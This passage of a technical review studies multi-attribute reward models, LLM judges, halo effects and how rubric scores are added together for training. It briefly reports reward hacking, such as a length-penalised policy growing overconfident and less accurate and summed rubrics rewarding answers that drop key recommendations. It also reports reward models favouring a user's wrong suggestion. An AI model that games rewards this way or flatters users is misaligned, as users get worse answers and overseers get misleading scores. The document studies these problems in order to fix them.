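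The benefit carried over to unfamiliar data. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, using human ratings from HelpSteer2 for the attribute heads, and then tested the preference head.

| Test | Preference head trained alone | Trained with attribute heads |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as training) | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| HHH-Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 73.4 | 83.2 |
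| MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 pairs, the scores rose from 70.3 to 77.4 on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1 to 73.0 on MT-Bench, so the network evidently had enough capacity for the five or so extra outputs.

Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which a high preference score implies decent attribute scores. Let $\mu$ be the average difference between the hidden vectors of preferred and rejected responses, and $w_i$ the head for attribute $i$. The condition is

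$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \cdot \mu \;\ge\; 0$$

They describe it as a positive total covariance between the preference score and the attribute scores. Each term is the average amount by which head $i$ scores preferred responses above rejected ones. If the condition holds, and some technical assumptions too, every response satisfies

$$\text{average attribute score} \;\ge\; c \times \text{preference score} - \varepsilon$$

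where $c$ is the average attribute gap between preferred and rejected responses, divided by the preference head's own gap.

The condition concerns only the sum, so gaps of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 satisfy it even though the last attribute gets worse as the preference score rises. In addition, $\varepsilon$ grows with the part of the attribute heads that is unrelated to preference, so the guarantee is weakest when the attributes carry the most separate information.

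A second theorem states that joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, because each task provides extra information about the network's shared parameters. The proof assumes that one setting of those parameters fits both tasks and that training finds it given enough data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover goals that need incompatible settings.

### Why sharing can help or harm

The effect on shared parameters depends on the gradients, which give the direction in which each loss rises fastest. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients for two goals, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the sum of their losses changes the first loss by about

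$$-\eta\left(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

When $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive, training on the second goal speeds up progress on the first. When the dot product is negative, training on the second goal slows that progress, and if the dot product is below $-\|g_1\|^2$, performance on the first goal gets worse.

Separate heads can prevent much of this conflict. A head for brevity and a head for verbosity could use the same direction of $h$ with opposite signs, so improving that direction would help both. A single head can't do this. Suppose the training data contains many pairs of a refusal and an answer, and the model can't tell from the prompts which goal applies. If half the labels favor the answer, the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is zero. If 70% do, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the model always ranks the answer first, including in the 30% of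 cases where the label favors the refusal. Adding dimensions to $h$ wouldn't change either result. Consistent with this, Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores, even on pairs that the mixed models ranked correctly.

Zhang and colleagues used separate heads, and their labels mostly agreed. The two studies therefore differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

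### Specialist heads for conflicting labels

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested one design on data with different amounts of conflict. They put eight heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter network, each predicting a score and its standard deviation. A large standard deviation moves the predicted preference toward 50% and shrinks the training update, so a head learns little from pairs whose scores it predicts with high uncertainty. Different heads can therefore specialize without labels for which attribute a pair is about. A small router, similar to the network that sets ArmoRM's weights, then learns to weight the heads for each prompt and context.

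HelpSteer2's attributes are mostly compatible. The eight heads' rankings were positively correlated on this dataset, and their average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for a single head. In the other dataset, RPR, the preferred response can change with the context, for example when one reader wants humor and another wants scientific rigor. The heads split into two groups on RPR, with strong negative correlations between the groups, and the gain over a single head was much larger, from 65.9% to 83.2%.

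| RPR attribute | Single head | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Humor | 88% | 89% |
| Scientific rigor | 33% | 92% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 96% |
| User-friendliness | 80% | 69% |

The single head scored well below chance on rigor, so it had learned a preference that was wrong for most of those pairs. Unlike the single head, PRISM had the advantage of training with context. But a fixed mixture of heads trained only on preference labels reached 78.4% on RPR, so context probably accounts for only part of PRISM's gain.

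PRISM's heads all read the same frozen vector, so that vector must have contained the information needed to judge rigor. The single score was the problem, because it can't rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Of the studies here, this is the clearest case of labels conflicting even though the vector had enough dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues also used PRISM as the reward model in rubric-based training, and the resulting policies did somewhat better on a general benchmark than policies trained with the single head. The strongest of their three policy models scored 20.2 with PRISM and 19.1 with the single head.

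### Subtracting an unwanted attribute

Developers often want to remove an attribute's influence rather than give it a head of its own. ArmoRM needs its verbosity correction because its weights can't be negative, so if most of its scores rise with length, their weighted sum will too. In symbols, the correction by Wang and colleagues is

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the multiple of the verbosity score that, when subtracted from score $i$, brings its rank correlation with verbosity to zero. Because both scores are linear in $h$, the subtraction is equivalent to replacing the head $w_i$ with $w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}}$.

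Suppose helpfulness, correctness and verbosity scores each have a variance of 1, and helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.6 with verbosity. Subtracting 0.6 times the verbosity score from the helpfulness and correctness scores removes their ordinary correlation with verbosity. It also removes 36% of each score's variance, including any real benefit of a fuller answer. The adjusted scores still have a correlation of $0.44/0.64 \approx 0.69$ with each other, so the method does little to separate them. It corrects a correlation in the data, and the calculation would be the same however many dimensions $h$ had.

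Such corrections can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured persistent biases in five reward models, four of them recent. In one test, each model had to score a correct solution to a school math problem above a wrong one. The older model succeeded 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was wordy. The recent models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, did worse when the correct solution was wordy. The accuracy of one fell from 81% to 56%.

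Fein and colleagues' own remedy acts on the hidden vector. Using pairs of wordy and concise solutions, they compute a unit vector $p$ for wordiness in the same way as Nadaf, and remove that component:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

With this change, the same recent model scored 82% on concise solutions and 76% on wordy ones. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points before the correction, and by less than 2 points in every model afterwards. Removing the length, hedging and answer-position directions together lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%, which suggests that these directions were largely separate from general quality.

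Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A reward model should favor agreement only when the user is right, but removing a single direction affects agreement in both cases, so this result isn't evidence of a shortage of dimensions either.

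### When optimization moves to another feature

Removing one unwanted feature from a reward can increase a policy's use of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused both changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change even with the penalty.

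A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward includes $aL + bC$, where $L$ is length and $C$ is expressed confidence, and training penalizes the policy with strength $\beta$ for moving away from its starting version. If $L$ and $C$ are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses and unrelated to the rest of the reward, the best policy changes average confidence by

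$$\Delta C = \frac{b\,\text{Var}(C) + a\,\text{Cov}(L, C)}{\beta}$$

Suppose $a$, $b$, $\beta$ and both variances equal 1. Hedging takes extra words, so let the covariance between length and confidence be −0.5. Confidence then rises by 0.5. If a developer removes the length term by setting $a$ to zero, confidence rises by 1, even though its own coefficient hasn't changed, because the reward for length no longer offsets part of the rise. With a covariance of +0.5, removing the length term would reduce the rise from 1.5 to 1.

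The effect of correcting a reward model depends on how attributes covary in the policy's responses, which can differ from how they covary in the data used to check the model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed, shift the problem to another feature, or lower true quality, depending on the starting policy, even when the results on a fixed test set are identical. No score computed only on that test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true reward. They class ArmoRM's verbosity subtraction as this kind of correction. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing reward model biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another feature.

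Their training experiment supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model penalized hedging by 27 points, so dropping a hedge would both raise the score and save tokens. But shorter answers might also be less accurate because they leave less room to work through a question, and confidence rose much less than accuracy fell.

This displacement requires only two correlated features. It can occur even if the reward model represents both perfectly, so adding dimensions wouldn't prevent it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on responses optimized against the corrected reward, using at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as accuracy. This check still covers only the features someone has thought to measure.

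## Interference when a language model grades each criterion

The bound on fixed linear heads does not apply directly to an LLM judge, because the judge takes the criterion as part of its input. A response's quality on one criterion can still affect the judge's score on another. The size of this effect is hard to measure because good qualities also tend to occur together in the responses.

### The criterion as part of the input

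Let $x$ be a response and $c_i$ the text of criterion $i$. A multi-attribute reward model and a judge that receives one criterion per call compute their scores as follows:

$$\text{reward model: } r_i = w_i \cdot h(x) \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } r_i = w \cdot h(x, c_i)$$

A judge that answers yes or no scores all $K$ criteria along the same direction $w$, the difference between the network's output vectors for "yes" and "no". This would be the worst possible overlap for the reward model's fixed heads, which all share one hidden vector. It causes no crosstalk in the judge, because each criterion is graded in a separate call, whose hidden vector has only one answer to store along $w$.

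The order of the criterion and the response in the prompt also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so the vectors for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If the criterion comes first, it can affect every vector computed for the response. If the response comes first, its vectors are the same for every criterion, so they must contain any information that a later criterion might require. Even then, the judge can use separate vectors for every word of the response, which together can hold far more information than the single vector read by a reward head.

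A judge that receives the whole rubric in one prompt also computes a new vector for each verdict. But its earlier verdicts are part of the text it is continuing, so the first four can influence the fifth.

Some evidence suggests that judges represent different criteria differently. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each. They recorded the hidden vector just before each score, split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, and looked for features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or more often on those experts had rated low. They found between 42 and 87 such features near the output, depending on the model and criterion.

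The researchers selected features separately on two halves of the data to see how much the sets varied by chance. On average, two sets for the same criterion shared 86% of their features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, while sets for different criteria shared 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen. However, each criterion's set also depended on different expert ratings, so the sets would have differed somewhat even if the prompt had no effect. Overlap between criteria doesn't prove leakage, because a feature that detects garbled sentences is relevant to both fluency and coherence.

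The same study found that judges can represent a criterion well and still score it badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the judges' fluency scores and the experts' was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Simple classifiers that Haldar and colleagues trained on the selected features reached 0.56 and 0.60. The classifiers learned from expert ratings, but using such ratings to adjust the judges' own scores closed only part of the gap. The prompt may have contributed to the poor scoring, since it penalized capitalization errors and all the summaries were in lowercase.

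A judge may also ignore much of what a criterion says. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model rewrote HealthBench criteria to mean the opposite, while the conversations and responses stayed the same. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But if some of them were errors, the judge was responding to something other than the criterion.

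### Scores that rise and fall together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, report an extreme case. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Each of four judges rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If every pair had a correlation of 0.93, the five criteria would have an effective dimension of 1.1. This is called factor collapse, in which criteria meant to be distinct behave like repeated measurements of a single quality.

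The judges' confusion is only one possible cause. The answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a very weak model's answers are likely to be worse in almost every way. The criteria's definitions also overlapped. Correctness included following instructions about style, and the judges' prompt stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

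Feuer and colleagues also had judges score some criteria in isolation. The absolute scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the collapse. This is weak evidence, because models of such unequal ability would probably keep their order under any sensible criterion. It also doesn't show whether a judge can recognize an individual answer that is correct but badly written.

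The overall verdicts often didn't follow from the criterion scores either. A formula that used the five scores, their squares and their products left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. Some of this may be because the prompt told judges to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks, which one fixed formula can't capture, and because the software recorded a tie in the 13% to 17% of DeepSeek judgments where it couldn't extract a score. Still, these results are a reason for caution about implicit aggregation, where the judge combines the criteria itself, though all four judges are well behind current models.

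Correlations are usually more moderate than this. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60, among five criteria across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The paper interprets this as two or three underlying factors, and the formula for effective dimension gives about 2. As with ArmoRM's verbosity correlations, these figures alone don't show why the criteria are correlated.

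### The same correlation from two causes

Suppose a judge scores accuracy and clarity, and each score is the true value plus an error. The true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.25, and the errors are unrelated to the true values. The covariance of the two scores is then the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{scores}) = \text{Cov}(\text{true values}) + \text{Cov}(\text{errors})$$

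In the first case, accuracy and clarity have a true correlation of 0.75, and the judge's errors on them are independent. In the second, the true correlation is 0.50, but the judge makes the same error on both, perhaps because attractive formatting raises both scores equally.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the true values | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Covariance of the errors | 0 | 0.25 |
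| Covariance of the scores | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of each score | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Correlation of the scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error as a share of the variance in the total | 12.5% | 25% |
| Error as a share of the variance in the difference | 50% | 0% |

The scores have the same variances and correlation in both cases, so these figures can't distinguish the cases. Each score is also equally accurate on its own. But the shared error cancels in the difference between the scores and adds up in their total, where it accounts for twice as large a share of the variance. A judge with this kind of halo would correctly report that a response was clearer than it was accurate, but would give a worse total for training.

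The quality measured by one criterion can also directly affect the score on another. Suppose the accuracy score is perfect, but the clarity score is 0.6 times the true clarity plus 0.4 times the true accuracy. The gap between the two scores is then only 60% of the true gap, and a true correlation of 0.50 rises to 0.80 in the scores. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar pattern, "Criteria Entanglement Bias", in which judges give similar scores on several dimensions even though some are objectively weaker.

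Researchers cannot separate real correlation from judge error using the scores alone. If they have trusted labels, they can subtract the true value from each score and check whether the errors correlate. Otherwise, they can edit a response to change one quality and check whether the scores for the others change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of these edits, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that the models they tested confused criteria. In the example of direct leakage, an edit that lowered accuracy by one point would lower the clarity score by 0.4. But if both scores depended on formatting, the same edit would leave the clarity score unchanged, and researchers would have to edit the formatting to detect the halo.

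### Measuring halo in essay scores

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human ratings in 1920, and educational researchers have since developed ways to measure it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied one of these methods to 12 LLM judges. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam on the exam's five competencies, giving all five scores in one reply. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

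The raw correlations between a judge's competency scores averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. The human scores had a raw average of 0.64. Strong writers tend to be strong in several competencies, so these figures overstate halo. The measure Sunkavalli used, residual halo, therefore starts by predicting each score from the essay's overall quality. The prediction comes from a many-facet Rasch model, which, apart from a small term for repeated scoring, is

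$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ score category $k$ on competency $d$. Higher essay quality ($\theta_n$) makes the higher category more likely, while a more severe judge ($\alpha_j$), a harder competency ($\delta_d$) or a harder step between categories ($\tau_k$) makes it less likely. The model gives an expected score for every judgment. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, divided by the standard deviation the model predicts.

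If the model predicts 120 points on grammar with a standard deviation of 40, and the judge gives 160, the residual is +1. A judge with a strong halo tends to have positive residuals on all five competencies for some essays and negative residuals on all five for others. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals across the ten pairs of competencies. For the 12 judges, it averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

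This measure doesn't isolate error completely. The model gives each essay a single quality value, so two competencies that really are more closely related than the others can have correlated residuals. A judge who rates an essay higher than the other judges on every competency also shows halo by this measure, even if that judge is right.

The comparison with human raters is inconclusive. The original plan was to compare the judges with trained raters of two sets of English essays. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled figure of 0.148. The judges' average exceeded the pooled figure by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10, but the judges and human raters had scored different essays in different languages, using different rubrics. After seeing this result, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays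 on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to the judges' and human raters' scores for each set.

| Essay set | Median of the LLM judges | Range of the LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Most of the judges now showed less halo than the people. The human scores had not changed, but the human halo figures rose because the statistical model now included the LLM judges. This probably happened because the 11 judges outnumber the two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. If a human rater disagrees with them about an essay as a whole, the disagreement appears in every trait's residual and counts as halo. The second comparison may therefore be biased against the people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns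 against comparing residual halo across studies with different essays or different groups of raters.

### Why a high reliability coefficient can mislead

Developers often assess a judge with a reliability statistic, such as Cronbach's alpha, because it needs no labels. For $K$ standardized criterion scores with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

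Test designers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a set of questions consistently measures one thing. For a rubric whose criteria are supposed to be distinct, a high alpha may be a bad sign, because it can result from a halo effect, in which the grader's overall impression influences the score on each criterion. If this effect raises the average correlation among five criteria from 0.5 to 0.8, alpha rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

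Alpha also depends heavily on which responses the judge scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers by including or leaving out the claims on a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, the form alpha takes for yes-or-no verdicts, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same measured reliability.

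In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of including each claim, and 0.68 when that chance varied widely between answers. KR-20 also depends on how the errors are distributed. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. The actual value was higher because the judge's errors clustered within questions and responses, and repeated errors in the same response raise KR-20 just as real differences in quality do.

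Feuer and colleagues calculated alpha in another way, separately for each criterion and with the benchmark questions as the items. They described the judges as having excellent internal consistency on correctness, completeness and style because alpha was about 0.90 or more for these criteria. But with 500 questions, an average correlation of only 0.018 between questions gives an alpha of 0.90. Zhu points out that comparing judges on one fixed benchmark removes the effect of the responses, but the judge with the highest alpha still may not be the most accurate.

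Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient from the correct verdicts as well as the judge's, and reporting how often the judge makes each kind of error. On this test, KR-20 did not reveal the judge's leniency. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

### One request or many

Putting the whole rubric into one prompt saves money. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese conversations with an average of 12.9 yes-or-no criteria each. With filtered criteria, three judges ranked 16 models in the same order. When the judges gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead, the two judges that differed most agreed on only seven of the 16 positions.

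Agreement on rankings doesn't show that the judges separated the criteria, though. One filter removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst model passed, which would tend to make the remaining criteria more alike. But the filter contributed only a little to the agreement, since every pair of judges agreed on at least 14 positions even without any filtering.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric at once. Three recent low-cost judges scored 1,021 items, such as essays and chatbot replies, from seven benchmarks with human labels. Judging one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests, compared with 1,021 for whole rubrics. The researchers also repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the items to see how many verdicts changed by chance.

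| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate requests, relative to whole rubrics | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |
| Same verdict with both methods | 75.7% | 88.4% | 77.4% |
| Same verdict when repeating the whole-rubric request | 86.2% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Change in accuracy with whole rubrics, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

Separate requests cost less than twice as much even though there were nearly five times as many, mainly because the judge reasons about each criterion and explains its verdict with either method. Providers also charge less for instructions repeated at the start of many prompts. DeepSeek's figure is less certain because its requests went through different suppliers at different prices. At list prices, separate requests would have cost 1.56 times as much.

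Changing the method altered more verdicts than repeating the same request did. On the repeated items, agreement was lower between the methods than between identical runs, by 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so unannounced model updates could explain some of the difference. Still, the presence of other criteria probably affects a judge's verdicts.

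Whole-rubric judging didn't make the verdicts less accurate overall. Luna and Gemini were slightly more accurate with whole rubrics, but only because of one set of learner essays, where both gained about 6 points. Without those essays, both were slightly less accurate with whole rubrics, by margins small enough to be due to chance.

Accuracy is a poor test for halo. In the worked example, each score was equally accurate whether the errors were independent or shared. The human labels used to measure accuracy may also contain halo. Rao and Callison-Burch note that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A judge that separated those two qualities better than the human raters did could therefore score lower on accuracy.

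### What separate calls remove and what they leave

Sunkavalli tested whether separate calls reduce halo by having six inexpensive judges rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays, with one call for each competency. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was not preregistered and the sample was small, but the result agrees with what one would expect when a judge scores each competency without its other scores in context.

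The lower correlation matters for the total because shared errors do not average out. If the residuals are entirely judge error and equally large for all five competencies, then at a correlation of 0.31 the average of the five scores has 45% of the error variance of a single score. At 0.16 it has 33%, and with independent errors it would have 20%. By this rough calculation, separate calls achieve about half of the improvement that independent errors would give.

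The remaining halo may arise because every call uses the same network to read the same response, so confident wording or neat formatting can raise all the scores. It can't come from the judge's earlier verdicts, because each call starts without them. The influence of wording and formatting would also help explain why some judges hardly react when a criterion is reversed.

Using a different model for each criterion might help, but perhaps not by much, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. On all seven benchmark panels with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Taking the median verdict of several judges never clearly improved on the best single judge.

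Criteria with overlapping wording also tend to get correlated verdicts, even when the judge grades each one in a separate call. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a check for verdicts that still depend on each other after accounting for a response's overall quality. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that were redundant in this sense was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. The judge may be entirely correct in such cases. If one criterion asks for the right dose and another asks for a safe dose, a single mistake can make the response fail both.

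## What is lost when criterion scores are added together

Criteria can interfere with each other even if the judge scores each one perfectly, because training uses only the total, so a gain on one criterion can hide a loss on another. With the $K$ scores in a list $c$ and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, in a list $\alpha$, the weighted sum is $r = \alpha \cdot c$. Bhattarai and colleagues describe this as a projection, because the reward depends only on how far $c$ extends in the direction set by $\alpha$. A change $\Delta c$ leaves the reward the same whenever $\alpha \cdot \Delta c = 0$. This is one equation in $K$ unknowns, so there are $K-1$ independent ways to exchange criteria without changing the reward. For instance, if accuracy has twice the weight of clarity, a response can lose 0.1 on accuracy and gain 0.2 on clarity for the same reward.

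Such exchanges are harmless if they match what the developer wants. A developer who would accept that loss of accuracy for that gain in clarity should be indifferent between the two responses. Adding the scores becomes a problem when a criterion is too important to trade for gains on others, or when the weights don't reflect how much each quality matters.

### How a wrong answer can score 0.8

Suppose a rubric has five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Four reward a response for explaining the causes, comparing the alternatives, listing the risks and suggesting next steps, and the fifth rewards a correct main conclusion. A thorough answer with the wrong conclusion scores 0.8, while a terse answer that meets only the fifth criterion scores 0.2. This can happen even when every criterion is judged accurately and the criteria are independent of one another.

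With a large enough weight for accuracy, an accurate response that fails the other four criteria can outscore an inaccurate one that meets them all. If the other four each keep a weight of 1, accuracy needs a weight above 4, which is more than half of the total. With thirty minor criteria, it would need a weight above 30. Even then, the policy can still trade accuracy for other criteria during training, because it maximizes expected reward, which depends on how often it meets each criterion. If accuracy has a weight of 5, expected reward still rises when the accuracy rate falls by five percentage points and the rate on one thoroughness criterion rises by more than 25.

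Adding scores also hides differences in difficulty. The expected reward is $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$, so an extra percentage point on an easy criterion adds as much as one on a hard criterion with the same weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to stay hydrated. If the two have equal weights, the reminder is a much easier way to raise the reward.

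The same study measured this incentive without training a model. The researchers edited a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion are no larger than noise. An answer that dropped the key recommendation but named an extra item would therefore score higher than the original.

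### Counting one quality several times

Overlapping criteria make the problem worse because they give a quality more weight than anyone chose. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses about longer opening hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other says less but scores higher because it makes a recommendation, which satisfies three nearly identical criteria.

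Correlated criteria distort the total more than their weights would indicate. In the five-criterion rubric, suppose each score has a variance of 1, the four thoroughness criteria always agree, and they are unrelated to accuracy. The total then has a variance of $4^2 + 1 = 17$. Thoroughness has 80% of the weight but accounts for 94% of the variance, and the total has a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy. If all five criteria were unrelated, that correlation would be 0.45. GRPO compares responses within a group by their totals, so thoroughness largely determines which ones it reinforces.

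Removing the duplicates would solve this particular problem, but criteria that agree on nearly every response so far may still describe different qualities.

### The case for adding

Adding scores has real advantages, starting with the averaging of independent judge errors. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the formula that Bhattarai and colleagues give for the error variance of the total is

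$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five equal criteria have a $K_{\text{eff}}$ of 5. Raising the weight of accuracy from 1 to 5, to stop thoroughness from outweighing it, lowers $K_{\text{eff}}$ to $81/29$, or about 2.8. So a large weight protects an essential criterion but also makes the total more sensitive to mistakes on that criterion.

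Correlated errors limit the benefit of a longer rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, bound the probability that a total picks the worse of two responses. Suppose each criterion favors the better response by an average of $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise on any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. With equal weights,

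$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the number of independent criteria that would give the same bound. At a correlation of 0.25, this number is 3.1 for ten criteria and 3.7 for forty, and it never exceeds 4 however many criteria are added.

The second advantage of a sum is partial credit. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria produce six possible totals, and suitable unequal weights can produce 32. A reward given only for perfect responses has two levels. Suppose a policy meets each criterion 30% of the time, independently. It meets all five in only 0.24% of responses, so about 96% of groups of 16 would contain no perfect response. With the reward for perfect responses only, every response in those groups would score zero, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. A sum would still distinguish a response that meets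 three criteria from one that meets none.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific documents, scoring answers to each question on 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks. They compared it only with the original model and a supervised version, so the gains show that training on summed scores can work, but not how much partial credit contributed.

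Averaging also shrinks differences between responses. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sorted the HealthBench criteria into five classes, including accuracy and completeness, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each prompt. The variance of the reward within a group of 16 responses was between 0.16 and 0.20 for each class alone, but 0.10 for the weighted total. They also prove that the total must vary less than the individual class scores whenever those scores have equal variance and no two are perfectly correlated. If the five classes had equal weights, the figures would imply an average correlation between class scores of a little over 0.4.

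GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking every difference in reward by the same factor has no effect. The smaller variance therefore doesn't weaken learning by itself, although Lan and colleagues argue that it does. The share of the variance that is noise matters more. If the judge's errors were independent across five equally weighted classes, averaging would cut the variance of those errors to a fifth, while the variance of the reward would fall only to a little over half. The total would then be a less noisy measure of overall quality than the score for any single class.

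Their alternative to adding the scores is to train on one class of criteria at a time. This raised final HealthBench scores at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a 0-to-1 scale. One possible reason is that completeness can't make up for poor accuracy while accuracy is the only reward. The order of the classes also affected the results, as one would expect if later stages partly undo earlier ones.

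### Splitting criteria and discounting overlap

Shen and colleagues try to improve the list of criteria before adding the scores. In their method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "gives good advice" into "recommends seeing a doctor within a day" and "explains which symptoms would be an emergency". One filter removes criteria that favor a weak model's response over a strong model's, and another removes near-duplicates. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

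The final step sets the weights. The bound on a wrong choice is lowest when the weights maximize

$$\frac{(w \cdot \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

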